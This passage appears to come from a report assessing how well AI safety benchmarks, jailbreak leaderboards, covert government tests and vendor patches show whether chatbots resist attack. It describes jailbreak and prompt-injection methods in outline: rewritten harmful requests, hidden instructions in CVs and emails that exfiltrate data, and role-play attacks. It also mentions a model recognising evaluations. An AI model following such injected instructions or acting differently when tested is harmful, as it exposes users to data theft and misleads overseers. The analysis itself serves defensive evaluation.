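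The rewriting could also change a request's setting, so the experiment does not show that wording alone made the difference. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and graded the answers, although Golchin and Wetter compared its grades with human ones. The grader had the original purpose of each request, which the model under test had to infer, so some answers counted as failures may have been reasonable replies to requests that looked innocent. A safeguard could also do well on such a test by refusing anything unusual, so a fair comparison would need harmless requests rewritten in the same way.

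Blunt prompts are still useful in benchmarks because some people do ask for harmful help openly, and a model should refuse them. But a model that refuses blunt prompts may still help someone who has thought about how to ask.

### Prompts in an unfamiliar style

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample to test whether models still refuse harmful requests when the requests are rewritten in a different style. The researchers took harmful requests from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and had a model rewrite them in five literary and scholarly styles. They tested 31 models on a benchmark of 7,047 items. The original requests succeeded 3.84 per cent of the time and the rewritten ones about 55 per cent, with success rates for individual styles ranging from 37 to 65 per cent.

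Developers differed far more on the rewritten prompts than the average on the original ones would suggest. Anthropic's models gave harmful answers to 16.7 per cent of the rewritten prompts and MiniMax's to 29.2 per cent, while several other developers' models exceeded 65 per cent. The rates for Anthropic and MiniMax were 14 and 28.9 percentage points higher than on the original prompts, which implies that Anthropic's models failed on nearly 3 per cent of the originals and MiniMax's on roughly 0.3 per cent. A buyer who compared the two on the original prompts would therefore have chosen MiniMax, even though its models failed more often on the rewritten ones.

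Here too, the researchers changed more than style, because they also embedded each request in a different kind of task. Three AI models graded the answers by majority vote, and people decided unclear cases. One of the three models had also done the rewriting. The paper's totals differ between passages by less than a percentage point.

Galisai and colleagues conclude that models lack a deep understanding of what it means to avoid harm, but a model might also produce these results if it recognised harmful purposes quite well and still gave priority to the task it was given. Either way, a low failure rate on plainly worded requests gives a buyer weak evidence about how the model handles reworded ones.

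### Answers that depend on the test's settings

Even when the prompts are fixed, a guardrail's score can depend on the instructions that accompany them. Young gave five of the guardrails the same prompts under seven different sets of instructions. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy stayed within a single percentage point, but Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6 per cent, which is worse than a coin toss, to 69.3 per cent.

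A guardrail's score also depends on whether the tester counts replies that can't be classified as blocked or as allowed. In this experiment, between 13 and 21 per cent of the replies from NVIDIA's guardrail could not be read as either "safe" or "unsafe".

### Graders that misjudge the answers

Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so testers usually have another language model, called a judge, decide which are harmful. Developers of these judges have generally reported high agreement with human reviewers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, the Canadian AI institute Mila and the Université de Montréal, tested whether this agreement holds when the answers come from jailbreak attempts.

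Researchers ran five kinds of attack on four openly available models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People then labelled 6,642 of the answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, which would mean that 78 per cent of these flags were false alarms. The paper gives the percentages the other way round, with 78 per cent harmful, but it also says that the number of answers fell steadily from the harmless end of the scale to the harmful end, which fits the counts.

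The researchers then compared four other judges with the human labels. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57 per cent in one place and 53 per cent in another, while guessing would give about 50 per cent on a balanced sample. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong.

These errors can make an attack look much more effective than it is. Testers commonly count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the answers it produces. One of the five attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If it makes all 10,000 and every answer is harmless, a judge that wrongly flags one answer in a thousand will still almost certainly flag at least one, and the attack will count as a success. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of the judge's flags that were correct.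 In one comparison, the attack that had looked strongest became the weakest.

A vendor could sometimes correctly argue from these results that its safeguard is better than its jailbreak scores suggest. But the judges' near-chance accuracy applies to difficult cases. People labelled only answers that one judge had already flagged, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge would probably mark correctly. For the same reason, the study doesn't measure how often judges miss harmful answers, the error that would make a safeguard look too strong.

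Grader error is also unlikely to account for the whole increase in attack success after prompts were rewritten, though it makes the size of the increase less certain. If only 22 per cent of the flagged answers to the rewritten prompts were harmful, the attack success rate would be about 19 per cent instead of 88 in Golchin and Wetter's AdvBench test, and about 12 per cent instead of 55 in the humanities benchmark. Both would still be at least three times the uncorrected rate for the original prompts.

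### From marks to a published grade

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 1.0 of AILuminate as an industry-standard benchmark of the risk and reliability of AI products. Testers turn thousands of marks into a grade. The benchmark covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, privacy and hate. Its prompts represent both unsophisticated and knowledgeable users, and MLCommons keeps the official set secret so that developers cannot train on it.

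A system's grade depends mainly on how often its answers break the benchmark's safety rules compared with a reference system's answers.

| Grade | Share of violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

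"Good" therefore means about as safe as a competitive system of the time. If the reference system gives violating answers to 10 per cent of prompts, a chatbot that gives them to 12 per cent is rated Good. If MLCommons later adopts a reference system with a rate of 3 per cent, the same chatbot will be rated Poor even though it has not changed.

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, added a jailbreak test, released as version 0.5. They sent 1,200 AILuminate prompts to 39 openly available text models, first unchanged and then altered by a range of known jailbreak tactics. Their main measure, the Resilience Gap, is the fall in the non-violating rate:

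Resilience Gap = non-violating rate without attack − non-violating rate under attack

Across the 39 models, the non-violating rate was 79.89 per cent without attack and 60.07 per cent under attack, so the share of violating answers doubled from about 20 to about 40 per cent. MLCommons states on its website that none of the models achieved a jailbreak score equal to its safety rating. Four still kept the same grade, because the grade bands are wide enough for a score to fall moderately within one band. Of the other 35, 29 dropped by one grade and six by two.

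A small gap between non-violating rates with and without attack does not necessarily mean that safeguards are strong. Sexual content had the smallest gap of any hazard, at 6.4 points, but also the lowest rates, at 59.3 per cent without attack and 52.9 per cent under it. The gap for hate was 25.7 points, yet the models did better on hate under attack, at 63.2 per cent, than on sexual content without attack. Buyers need both rates as well as the gap.

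The average also understates what a capable attacker could do, because it gives every tactic equal weight, including one that had almost no effect. An attacker can choose the tactic that works best on a particular system. All but one of the tactics reduced at least one model's score by more than 30 points. Goel and colleagues state that the grade is not an assessment of risk.

The grader's errors can also distort the score. On a sample of 921 items altered by the jailbreak tactics, it missed 17.1 per cent of violating answers and wrongly flagged 29.7 per cent of acceptable ones. If v is the true share of violating answers under attack, the grader should flag a share of 0.829v + 0.297(1 − v). The reported share is 39.93 per cent, which implies that v is about 19 per cent, so the true non-violating rate would be about 81 per cent rather than 60.

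The same correction fails for the unaltered prompts. A grader that wrongly flags 29.7 per cent of acceptable answers would flag at least that share of all answers, but it flagged only about 20 per cent, so its false-alarm rate must be lower when there is no attack. Some of the Resilience Gap may therefore come from the grader becoming less accurate under attack, rather than from the models becoming less safe.

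It is hard to say how much the grader's errors affect the gap, because the error rates come from a small sample and may vary between models. If the grader wrongly flagged 20 per cent of acceptable answers under attack instead of 29.7 per cent, the corrected non-violating rate would be about 68 per cent. If it also made no errors on the unaltered prompts, the gap would be 12 points. Goel and colleagues used the same grader for both halves of the test, but this makes the comparison fair only if the grader makes the same errors in both. They acknowledge that its accuracy would not be acceptable in a version 1.0, but argue that its signal is stable enough to support grades.

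In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) followed this with version 0.7, whose method starts from a taxonomy of single-turn jailbreaks, meaning attacks made in one message. MLCommons presents the method as a remedy for ad hoc testing, which makes results hard to defend. Choosing tactics systematically would make it clearer what the average covers, but it would not by itself make the grader more accurate.

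### What benchmarks are still good for

Despite their many sources of error, benchmarks are useful to buyers because they test every system with the same prompts and the same grader. Expert attackers are expensive, and when two teams attack two systems in different ways, their results are difficult to compare. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point complained in 2026 that public benchmarks of safety are scarce compared with those of ability, and that developers mostly test safety privately against standards they set themselves. Without the public benchmarks, buyers would have even less evidence about safety.

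Goel and colleagues also argue that developers of the most secure systems have little reason to keep improving their defences if they can't show customers the difference. FAR.AI, a research organisation, has tried to show that difference in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably.

Fixed tests are also well suited to catching safeguards that get worse when a developer updates a model. If the vendor runs the same 1,200 prompts before and after each update and the refusal rate falls from 98 to 91 per cent, it has good reason to hold the update back, even if neither figure is good evidence of how well the safeguards would withstand a determined attacker. Goel and colleagues suggest that companies using ISO/IEC 42001 set a maximum acceptable Resilience Gap for each hazard before release. That would give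 the company's management system a measurable target for jailbreak resistance, which the standard does not set.

Benchmarks can also expose weak models without an expert attacker. In Golchin and Wetter's experiment, the version of Grok 4 they tested gave harmful answers to 36 per cent of the original HarmBench prompts, which are plain requests. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 0.5 per cent.

The comparison is much less reliable at the other end of the scale. When the HarmBench requests were rewritten once, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 89 per cent of them, the highest rate of the ten models, while Grok 4's rate was 80 per cent. On AdvBench, GPT-4o had the second-lowest rate after rewriting, so it was not consistently the weakest. A buyer could reasonably reject a model that gives harmful answers to many plain requests, but would have little basis for choosing between two that refuse nearly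 all of them.

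## What independent testers found when they attacked the safeguards

When two models both refuse nearly every fixed prompt, a buyer can look for results from testers who changed tactics when an attack failed. Researchers run such tests in laboratories, against published defences or named models, and investigators run them covertly, posing as ordinary customers of a finished product. In both settings, testers got past safeguards that had done well against fixed prompts, although some models resisted far better than others.

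### Retests of published defences

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reported that most of twelve published defences failed against adaptive testing. Their inventors had first described many of the twelve as nearly unbreakable. The paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a computer-security conference. Nine of its fourteen authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies sell products that need such defences, so they have little to gain from exaggerating the problem.

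The inventors may well have reported their results honestly. People who design a defence often test it themselves, and once it beats the attacks they know about, they have little reason to spend months looking for an attack that works. But a company that adopted one of these defences because of its original score could still have had false assurance, since the score did not cover an attacker who had studied the defence.

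Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains from persistence. Their benchmark, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another acting as an agent. The attacker sees how the defender responded and can change its approach in the next round, while the defender has no memory of earlier rounds. The attack success rate was between 0 and 1 per cent when the researchers counted only the first round, and between 8.3 and 19.0 per cent when they allowed 15. The scenarios, attackers, defenders and scoring were the same in both cases, so a vendor could truthfully quote either range.

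Some of this increase may come from repetition rather than adaptation. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per round would succeed at least once in 15 independent rounds about 14 per cent of the time. Chances of 0.6 to 1.4 per cent per round would produce roughly the whole range that Jain and colleagues found. We therefore can't tell from the two sets of figures how much the attackers learned from earlier replies. This hardly matters to a buyer, because the one-round score would have missed the weakness either way.

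The attacks were also unlike those in existing benchmarks, scoring between 0.02 and 0.14 on a common measure of text similarity, where 1 means that two texts match. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so if one red team finds no successful attacks, another still might.

Defenders with similar average scores could differ greatly in a single scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 let through 8.3 per cent of attacks overall and GPT-5.4 let through 11.1 per cent, which Jain and colleagues treat as equivalent. In one scenario, however, attacks on Opus succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and for Google's Gemini. The 945 released transcripts work out at 15 contests per defender in each scenario, so these rates correspond to about nine successful attacks on Opus and one on each of the others. Even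 with so few contests, the 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap (36 to 80 per cent for Opus and 1 to 30 per cent for the others).

No defender was consistently the best, either. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was only 0.21 across the scenarios. The recruitment agency's manager would do better to choose a model by its results in the scenario most like her chatbot's work than by its average score.

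The benchmark may exaggerate the danger to her because its attacker sees every reply, whereas a candidate who hides instructions in a CV may learn only whether the agency offers an interview. The benchmark also assumes a defender without memory, which is fairly realistic for software that reads each CV separately but less so for a chatbot that can look back over a long conversation.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

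An expert with enough time will probably get past most safeguards, so how much effort an attack takes is more informative than whether it succeeds. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, FAR.AI expressed that effort in dollars. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic parts and built a toolkit that recombines them automatically. They then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models under identical conditions. The prompts asked for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

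FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For each model, it estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreak found? | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Yes | $58 for one that worked in every domain tested; $24 for cyber alone |
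| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | More than $14,000, if one exists |

Testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models and none for the two stronger ones. Unlike scores on fixed prompts, these results distinguish between models at the top of the scale. They also reflect the effort needed to find one jailbreak that works, whereas AILuminate's jailbreak score averages over all tactics.

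The $14,000 figure is a lower limit on the cost, not an estimate of it. Like the bound from the rule of three, it shows how large a weakness the testers could have missed. All the estimates assume a low-effort attacker. FAR.AI found that for some models, an attacker with expertise could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, so their costs could be much lower.

The three-quarters threshold also means that a jailbreak that worked on 70 per cent of the requests in a domain would not count as universal, although it would probably satisfy somebody who wanted one particular answer. Testers can therefore report "no universal jailbreak found" even if they obtained quite a few harmful answers.

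Only the first person to find a jailbreak bears the cost. Anyone who then obtains a copy can use it for free until the developer notices and blocks it. A cost of $14,000 might deter someone acting on impulse, but it would be a small expense for an organised group.

Finally, the leaderboard covers safeguards against helping with mass harm, which leading developers have strong reasons to prevent. FAR.AI attributes the most robust safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. A vendor that builds a recruitment chatbot on Claude Fable 5 benefits from that investment if a candidate asks about nerve agents, but whether the chatbot keeps interview questions confidential depends much more on the vendor's own work.

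### Why the Minimal Standard is only a floor

Together with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which defines the attacks that a frontier model should withstand. It includes only attacks for which other developers already run a working defence, so a developer whose model falls short can't claim that no defence exists.

FAR.AI calls the standard a floor because a pass means much less than a failure. Version 1.0 covers a base set of popular techniques and systematic ways of combining them, but FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to an unpublished attack, or to an expert who works on it for a week. FAR.AI says that passing does not certify a model as secure.

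Readers may forget this caveat once the standard is in use. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard in public procurement. That would be better than asking for a SOC 2 report, since the standard at least concerns jailbreaks. But vendors would then have a reason to advertise that they meet it and to train their models on the published techniques. FAR.AI's unpublished attacks offer some protection against this, provided testers use them and replace them when they become known.

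FAR.AI also argues that the whole field's safety depends on its weakest accessible models, because an attacker refused by one chatbot can try another company's. This is a good reason for a government to set a minimum standard for safeguards. The argument is weaker for the recruitment agency, because its candidates have to attack the chatbot the agency uses.

### Covert tests of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 by having its staff play the part of attackers. It published its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, on 18 November 2026. GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing intended to kill many people and sabotage of the power grid to damage the economy, and randomly assigned two of the chatbots to each. It labelled the results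 A to D without disclosing which company was which.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators used personal accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prewritten prompts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. The prompts failed on all four chatbots. If the investigators had stopped there, as a static test does, every chatbot would have had a perfect score.

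The testers then improvised follow-up questions based on each chatbot's replies. GAO had decided in advance to end a test once the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. All four chatbots produced such information in less than 12 hours. GAO withheld its prompts and said only that the techniques that got past the safeguards were common.

Every chatbot refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point. But one company suspended the investigators' account only after the test ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors caused those deletions.

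GAO then checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with specialists, and judged them largely viable. This is an unusually demanding test of the answers, because GAO assessed whether a person could probably carry out a plan made with the information.

The plans contained errors, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date when no event was taking place, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. GAO also changed or omitted some checks for safety reasons, and it did not claim that any attack would have succeeded.

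The laboratory and covert tests differ in nearly every part of their design:

| | *Adaptive Adversaries* | FAR.AI's leaderboard | GAO's covert tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | AI agents in 21 scenarios | Four named models | Four consumer chatbots |
| Attacker | Language models that revise their attacks | An automated toolkit, with some expert guidance | Investigators posing as ordinary users |
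| What counts as a failure | An attack succeeds within 15 rounds | One jailbreak works on more than three quarters of a domain's harmful requests | The chatbot gives potentially feasible information for an attack |
| Amount of testing | 945 published contests | Several hundred thousand prompts | Four tests |
| Can readers compare the models? | Yes | Yes | No |

FAR.AI tested newer models and looked for a reusable jailbreak, while GAO needed only one plan from each chatbot and had a person reading every reply and deciding what to try next. These differences help explain how Claude and ChatGPT could resist FAR.AI's attacks but still give GAO's investigators the plans they wanted. A buyer who saw only the leaderboard might think that ordinary users couldn't get past the strongest models' safeguards. GAO's results alone would not show that some models are far harder to break than others.

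### What OpenAI's review of 325 responses counted

Brinsa reports that OpenAI told GAO in a letter that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its current policy expectations. That is a pass rate of 99.1 per cent, but in GAO's judgement the chatbot had helped to plan an attack.

The 99.1 per cent figure applies to the older version of ChatGPT that GAO tested, not to GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model that press accounts also mention. OpenAI judged the older version's 325 responses by the policy in force at the time of its review, then ran the same requests through GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK reported that the newer model generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, OpenAI told GAO that GPT-6 Astra also refused the prompts that had led to the three failures.

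OpenAI's figure and GAO's finding differ partly because OpenAI counted responses and GAO counted tests. ChatGPT gave 325 responses but had only one test, which it failed. GAO's count matters more to an attacker, because 322 acceptable replies don't stop him if the other three give him what he needs. Even if the failures had been spread evenly through the conversations, he would have met one about every 108 replies.

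The number of responses also depends on what the tester asks. Investigators who asked more harmless questions on the way to the same plan would have raised the pass rate without making ChatGPT any safer. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, told FedScoop that one company had reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh did not name the company, but the number of prompts suggests it was OpenAI. If so, leaving out the benign third would raise the failure rate from 0.9 to about 1.4 per cent.

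Another possibility is that individually acceptable answers add up to something harmful, which a reviewer who grades each reply separately would miss. It isn't clear how far this happened here. In a related objection, OpenAI said GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from outside research and from what the investigators supplied themselves. The objection has some basis, because MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. OpenAI's own finding of three failures supports that reply, at least in part.

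The pass rate per response still helps developers find and fix particular failures, and it gives a rough idea of what people who ask a single question will see. But a company that wants to know whether its safeguards stop a persistent user has to grade whole conversations and report how many ended with the user getting harmful help.

The GPT-6 Astra replay turned an adaptive test into a static one. The investigators had written each follow-up in response to the old model's last reply, and the replay sent those same messages to the new model. If they had been testing GPT-6 Astra directly, they would have read its refusals and tried something else. The replay shows that those particular messages no longer work as well, but GAO's own prewritten prompts had also failed. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and GAO did not verify it.

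### How much weight the covert tests can bear

Anthropic objected that GAO's tests included too few trials for statistical significance, captured a single point in time and could not support comparisons between the chatbots. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with all three points. GAO tested each chatbot on only one scenario, so the results don't show whether the ones that gave bombing plans would also have given plans for attacking the grid.

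GAO's team succeeded on all four chatbots, which is informative even with so few trials. If a team like this had an average chance of success below 47 per cent across the four chatbots, and the tests were independent, it would succeed on all four less than one time in twenty. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with safeguards that usually stop such investigators, although it gives no reliable rate for any one company.

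Anthropic also pointed out that GAO had no baseline. Someone with a search engine and the same 12 hours might have assembled a similar plan, in which case the chatbot added little. GAO did not measure uplift, the researchers' term for how much a chatbot adds to what someone could do without it. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that any advantage in speed was outside its scope. Yet in its summary of the report, GAO states that the information was not new but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months".

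Uplift matters a great deal for estimating how much the chatbots increase the danger of an attack, but it matters less for the question of false assurance. The companies had built safeguards to refuse this kind of help, and the safeguards did not prevent it, whether or not a library would have been just as useful.

Outsiders also cannot repeat the tests, because GAO withheld its prompts, with good reason. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asked GAO for any additional detail it could share, so that the company could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards.

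The tests also did not cover what happens after a conversation ends. A company might review a suspicious account the next day and alert the police well before anyone could act on a plan. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* argues that the importance of GAO's findings depends on the other defences behind the chatbot, most of which it describes as unfinished. Such defences may have caused the late suspension and deletions in GAO's tests, but by then the investigators had the information.

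The results should not have surprised the companies. GAO had written in *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (December 2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. Anthropic told GAO that it layers its safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. Walsh's explanation was that the chatbots are built to be helpful, and that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology".

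Some chatbots give harmful help with much less persistence. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots with prompts that contained clues to a user's violent intentions. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97 per cent. Only Claude consistently discouraged users, doing so in 76 per cent of its responses. This kind of test clearly identifies the weakest products, but even the best result is poor evidence that a chatbot will withstand a patient attacker, since Claude was also one of the four chatbots that gave GAO's investigators usable information.

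### Which model and account the testers attacked

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it had improved "every layer" of its technology. These claims are plausible because about seven months is a long time in this industry. Homeland Security News Wire lists the tested versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, and at least OpenAI had a new family of models by the time the report came out.

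An old pass, however, is no better evidence about a new model than an old failure. A vendor that dismisses GAO's findings because they concern last spring's chatbot should be as willing to withdraw a refusal score from last spring. FAR.AI's favourable result for GPT-5.6 Sol does not carry over to GPT-6 Astra either, and FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models appear.

New models are not always harder to jailbreak. In documentation for a later pair of models, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said it had observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. Zvi thinks this only partly solved the problem. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. That strengthens the case for covert tests, since a model has less reason to suspect a test when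 it seems to be talking to an ordinary customer.

Results can also differ between products that a company sells at the same time under the same name. In October 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5, had resisted a jailbreak that often worked on the smaller model ChatGPT switched users to when they reached their usage limit. A customer who had read about the flagship's performance could therefore have been using the weaker model without realizing it. These models are now old, but the problem remains for any product that sends some requests to a cheaper model when demand is high or a user's allowance runs out.

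The same difficulty arises with Google's models. FAR.AI attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GAO attacked Gemini 3 Flash, which belongs to Google's lighter and faster line. The safeguards failed in both tests, but neither result alone would have shown that the other model's safeguards would fail.

Test results can also depend on the type of account. SpaceXAI told GAO that it applies different moderation policies to registered, paid accounts in the United States, which it considers less risky than free or foreign ones. GAO's investigators started on free plans and later paid for three of the four services to get higher usage limits. Their result for Grok may therefore not apply to a free user in another country, and a good result from a free account would not necessarily apply to a paying customer.

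The recruitment agency's manager can deal with much of this by questioning the vendor. She should ask which models the chatbot can use, including any fallbacks, and whether the vendor's test results cover each one. She should also ask whether the testers attacked the chatbot through the same kind of account and with the same settings that her candidates will have. If the vendor can provide results only for the flagship model, she has none for the conversations that the smaller model will handle.

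## Patches that left the underlying flaw in place

All four companies whose chatbots failed GAO's covert tests replied that their products had since improved. Developers often respond to reports of a successful attack this way, and they have usually changed something. A customer who hears that a vendor has fixed a weakness may then trust the safeguard more than before the attack, but whether that trust is justified depends on what the vendor changed.

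### Three kinds of repair

Suppose a candidate hides a line of text in a CV that makes a recruitment agency's chatbot give the CV top marks and book an interview. The vendor could block the reported input by rejecting any CV that contains that line. It could retrain the chatbot or add a filter to handle a class of inputs, in this case any CV that contains instructions. Or it could remove the access that makes the failure harmful, by taking away the chatbot's ability to book interviews.

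| Repair | What it leaves behind | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Block the reported input | The chatbot still follows hidden instructions, so a candidate can reword the line | Reworded versions of the attack |
| Retrain the model or add a filter for a class of inputs | Attacks that the model or filter fails to recognise, and harmless CVs that it wrongly rejects | New attacks of the same class, and harmless inputs that resemble them |
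| Remove the access | The chatbot can still be fooled, and can still do harm with any access it keeps | An attempt to use the access, assuming that the attacker has already fooled the model |

If the vendor then resends the original CV, the candidate gets no interview, whichever repair the vendor made. The block catches the line, the filter detects it as an instruction, and a chatbot that can't book interviews won't book one even if it still gives the CV top marks. The retest is worth doing because a repair that fails it hasn't worked. But all three repairs should pass, so the manager learns almost nothing from a pass about which one she has.

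A filter works only as well as it recognises the inputs it is meant to block. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a deliberately difficult safety test of a system that monitors for high-risk material. The system caught 94.8 per cent of such material in biology and 80.6 per cent in cybersecurity, so it missed almost a fifth of the cybersecurity material. Filters can also stop legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter cyber safeguards cause friction for harmless users, and it lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

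Removing access depends much less on how the model behaves, provided the vendor enforces the removal in software rather than by instructing the model. SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, warns that a model may refuse a malicious request while the system around it would still permit the action. It recommends that testers simulate a model that cooperates with the attacker and check that the system still blocks the action. This kind of repair makes the product less useful, and some harm may remain, since a recruiter who sees the inflated mark may book the interview herself.

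### An old jailbreak and a new model

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The attacks exploited a weakness that was already public, because somebody had shared a jailbreak for DeepSeek's earlier model, V3.2, on social media. DeepSeek had since released V4-Pro, which refused every harmful request that the researchers made directly. FAR.AI does not cite any claim by DeepSeek that it had fixed the jailbreak, but a buyer who saw the perfect refusal score could easily have assumed that the new model was safer.

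The old jailbreak worked on V4-Pro without changes. It took an attacker about 15 minutes and succeeded on 100 per cent of requests across the domains tested: cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Two other attacks took 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its harmful answers were also detailed.

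This may be a missing patch rather than a failed one, since Struppek and colleagues leave open whether DeepSeek had updated its safeguards at all. Either way, DeepSeek could have found the weakness before release by trying a known attack on its new model. Passing a retest with the original attack proves little, but V4-Pro would have failed one.

V4-Pro is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download it and run it independently. The researchers attacked it through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could still add a filter. DeepSeek cannot patch copies that other people have already downloaded, so anyone who builds a product on one has to supply the missing safeguards.

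In "Do Anything Now," an older and more famous jailbreak, a user asks a chatbot to play a character that has no restrictions. According to GAO's December 2025 overview, developers have programmed their systems to stop this attack, but other role-playing methods can still succeed, particularly in combination with other techniques. A developer could truthfully claim to block "Do Anything Now" while its model remained vulnerable to other role-playing attacks.

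GAO names no systems, gives no success rates, and notes that the overview is not an audit product. The overview is therefore better evidence that the pattern exists than of how often it occurs. GAO advises that developers will have to keep monitoring for new weaknesses, but observes that their incentives mostly favour better performance over security.

### Two fixes for data leaks in ChatGPT

*ShadowLeak* (2025), from the security company Radware, describes a prompt injection weakness that arose when a user connected ChatGPT to a Gmail account and allowed it to browse the web. An attacker could use hidden instructions to make ChatGPT send out private data without the user clicking anything. The data left from OpenAI's servers rather than from the user's computer.

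Radware reported the weakness to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and on 3 September OpenAI told Radware it had fixed the problem. Radware's public advisory later that month said that OpenAI had "confirmed and fixed the vulnerability". This was probably true of the attack Radware had demonstrated, but a customer could easily have taken it to mean that hidden instructions could no longer extract data from a connected account.

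Radware then found another way to steal data from ChatGPT, which it named ZombieAgent and described as building on ShadowLeak. It reported the attack to OpenAI before publishing it in January 2026. A press report, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, describes the case as part of a cycle in which a developer blocks an attack and researchers revive it with a simple tweak. It attributes the cycle to guardrails that block a particular technique without fixing the broader class of weakness.

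OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) dates OpenAI's second fix to December 2025. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI limited which links from emails the agent may open. The fix works partly by removing access, which closes a route for sending data out even if an email has fooled the agent. An attacker who wants the agent to delete a file or send a misleading reply may not need that route. OpenAI wrote in the same month that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, so it presumably did not consider the second fix a complete solution.

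Radware sells security products and benefits from publicity about such weaknesses. But OpenAI made a second repair, which is good evidence that the first left something important unfixed.

### Limits on Grok's image editing

The result of retesting Grok depended on where the tester used it. Around the start of 2026, people used its new image-editing feature to sexualise photographs of women and children. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's X account that acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. On 14 January, X announced that it had added new technical measures.

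Desmarais (2026) reports in Euronews that a think tank analyzed Grok's output in the middle of that month and found that an overwhelming majority of the material depicted nudity or sexual activity. This is weak evidence that the repair had failed, because some of the material may have dated from before the announcement and Grok had a "spicy mode" that deliberately allowed adult content.

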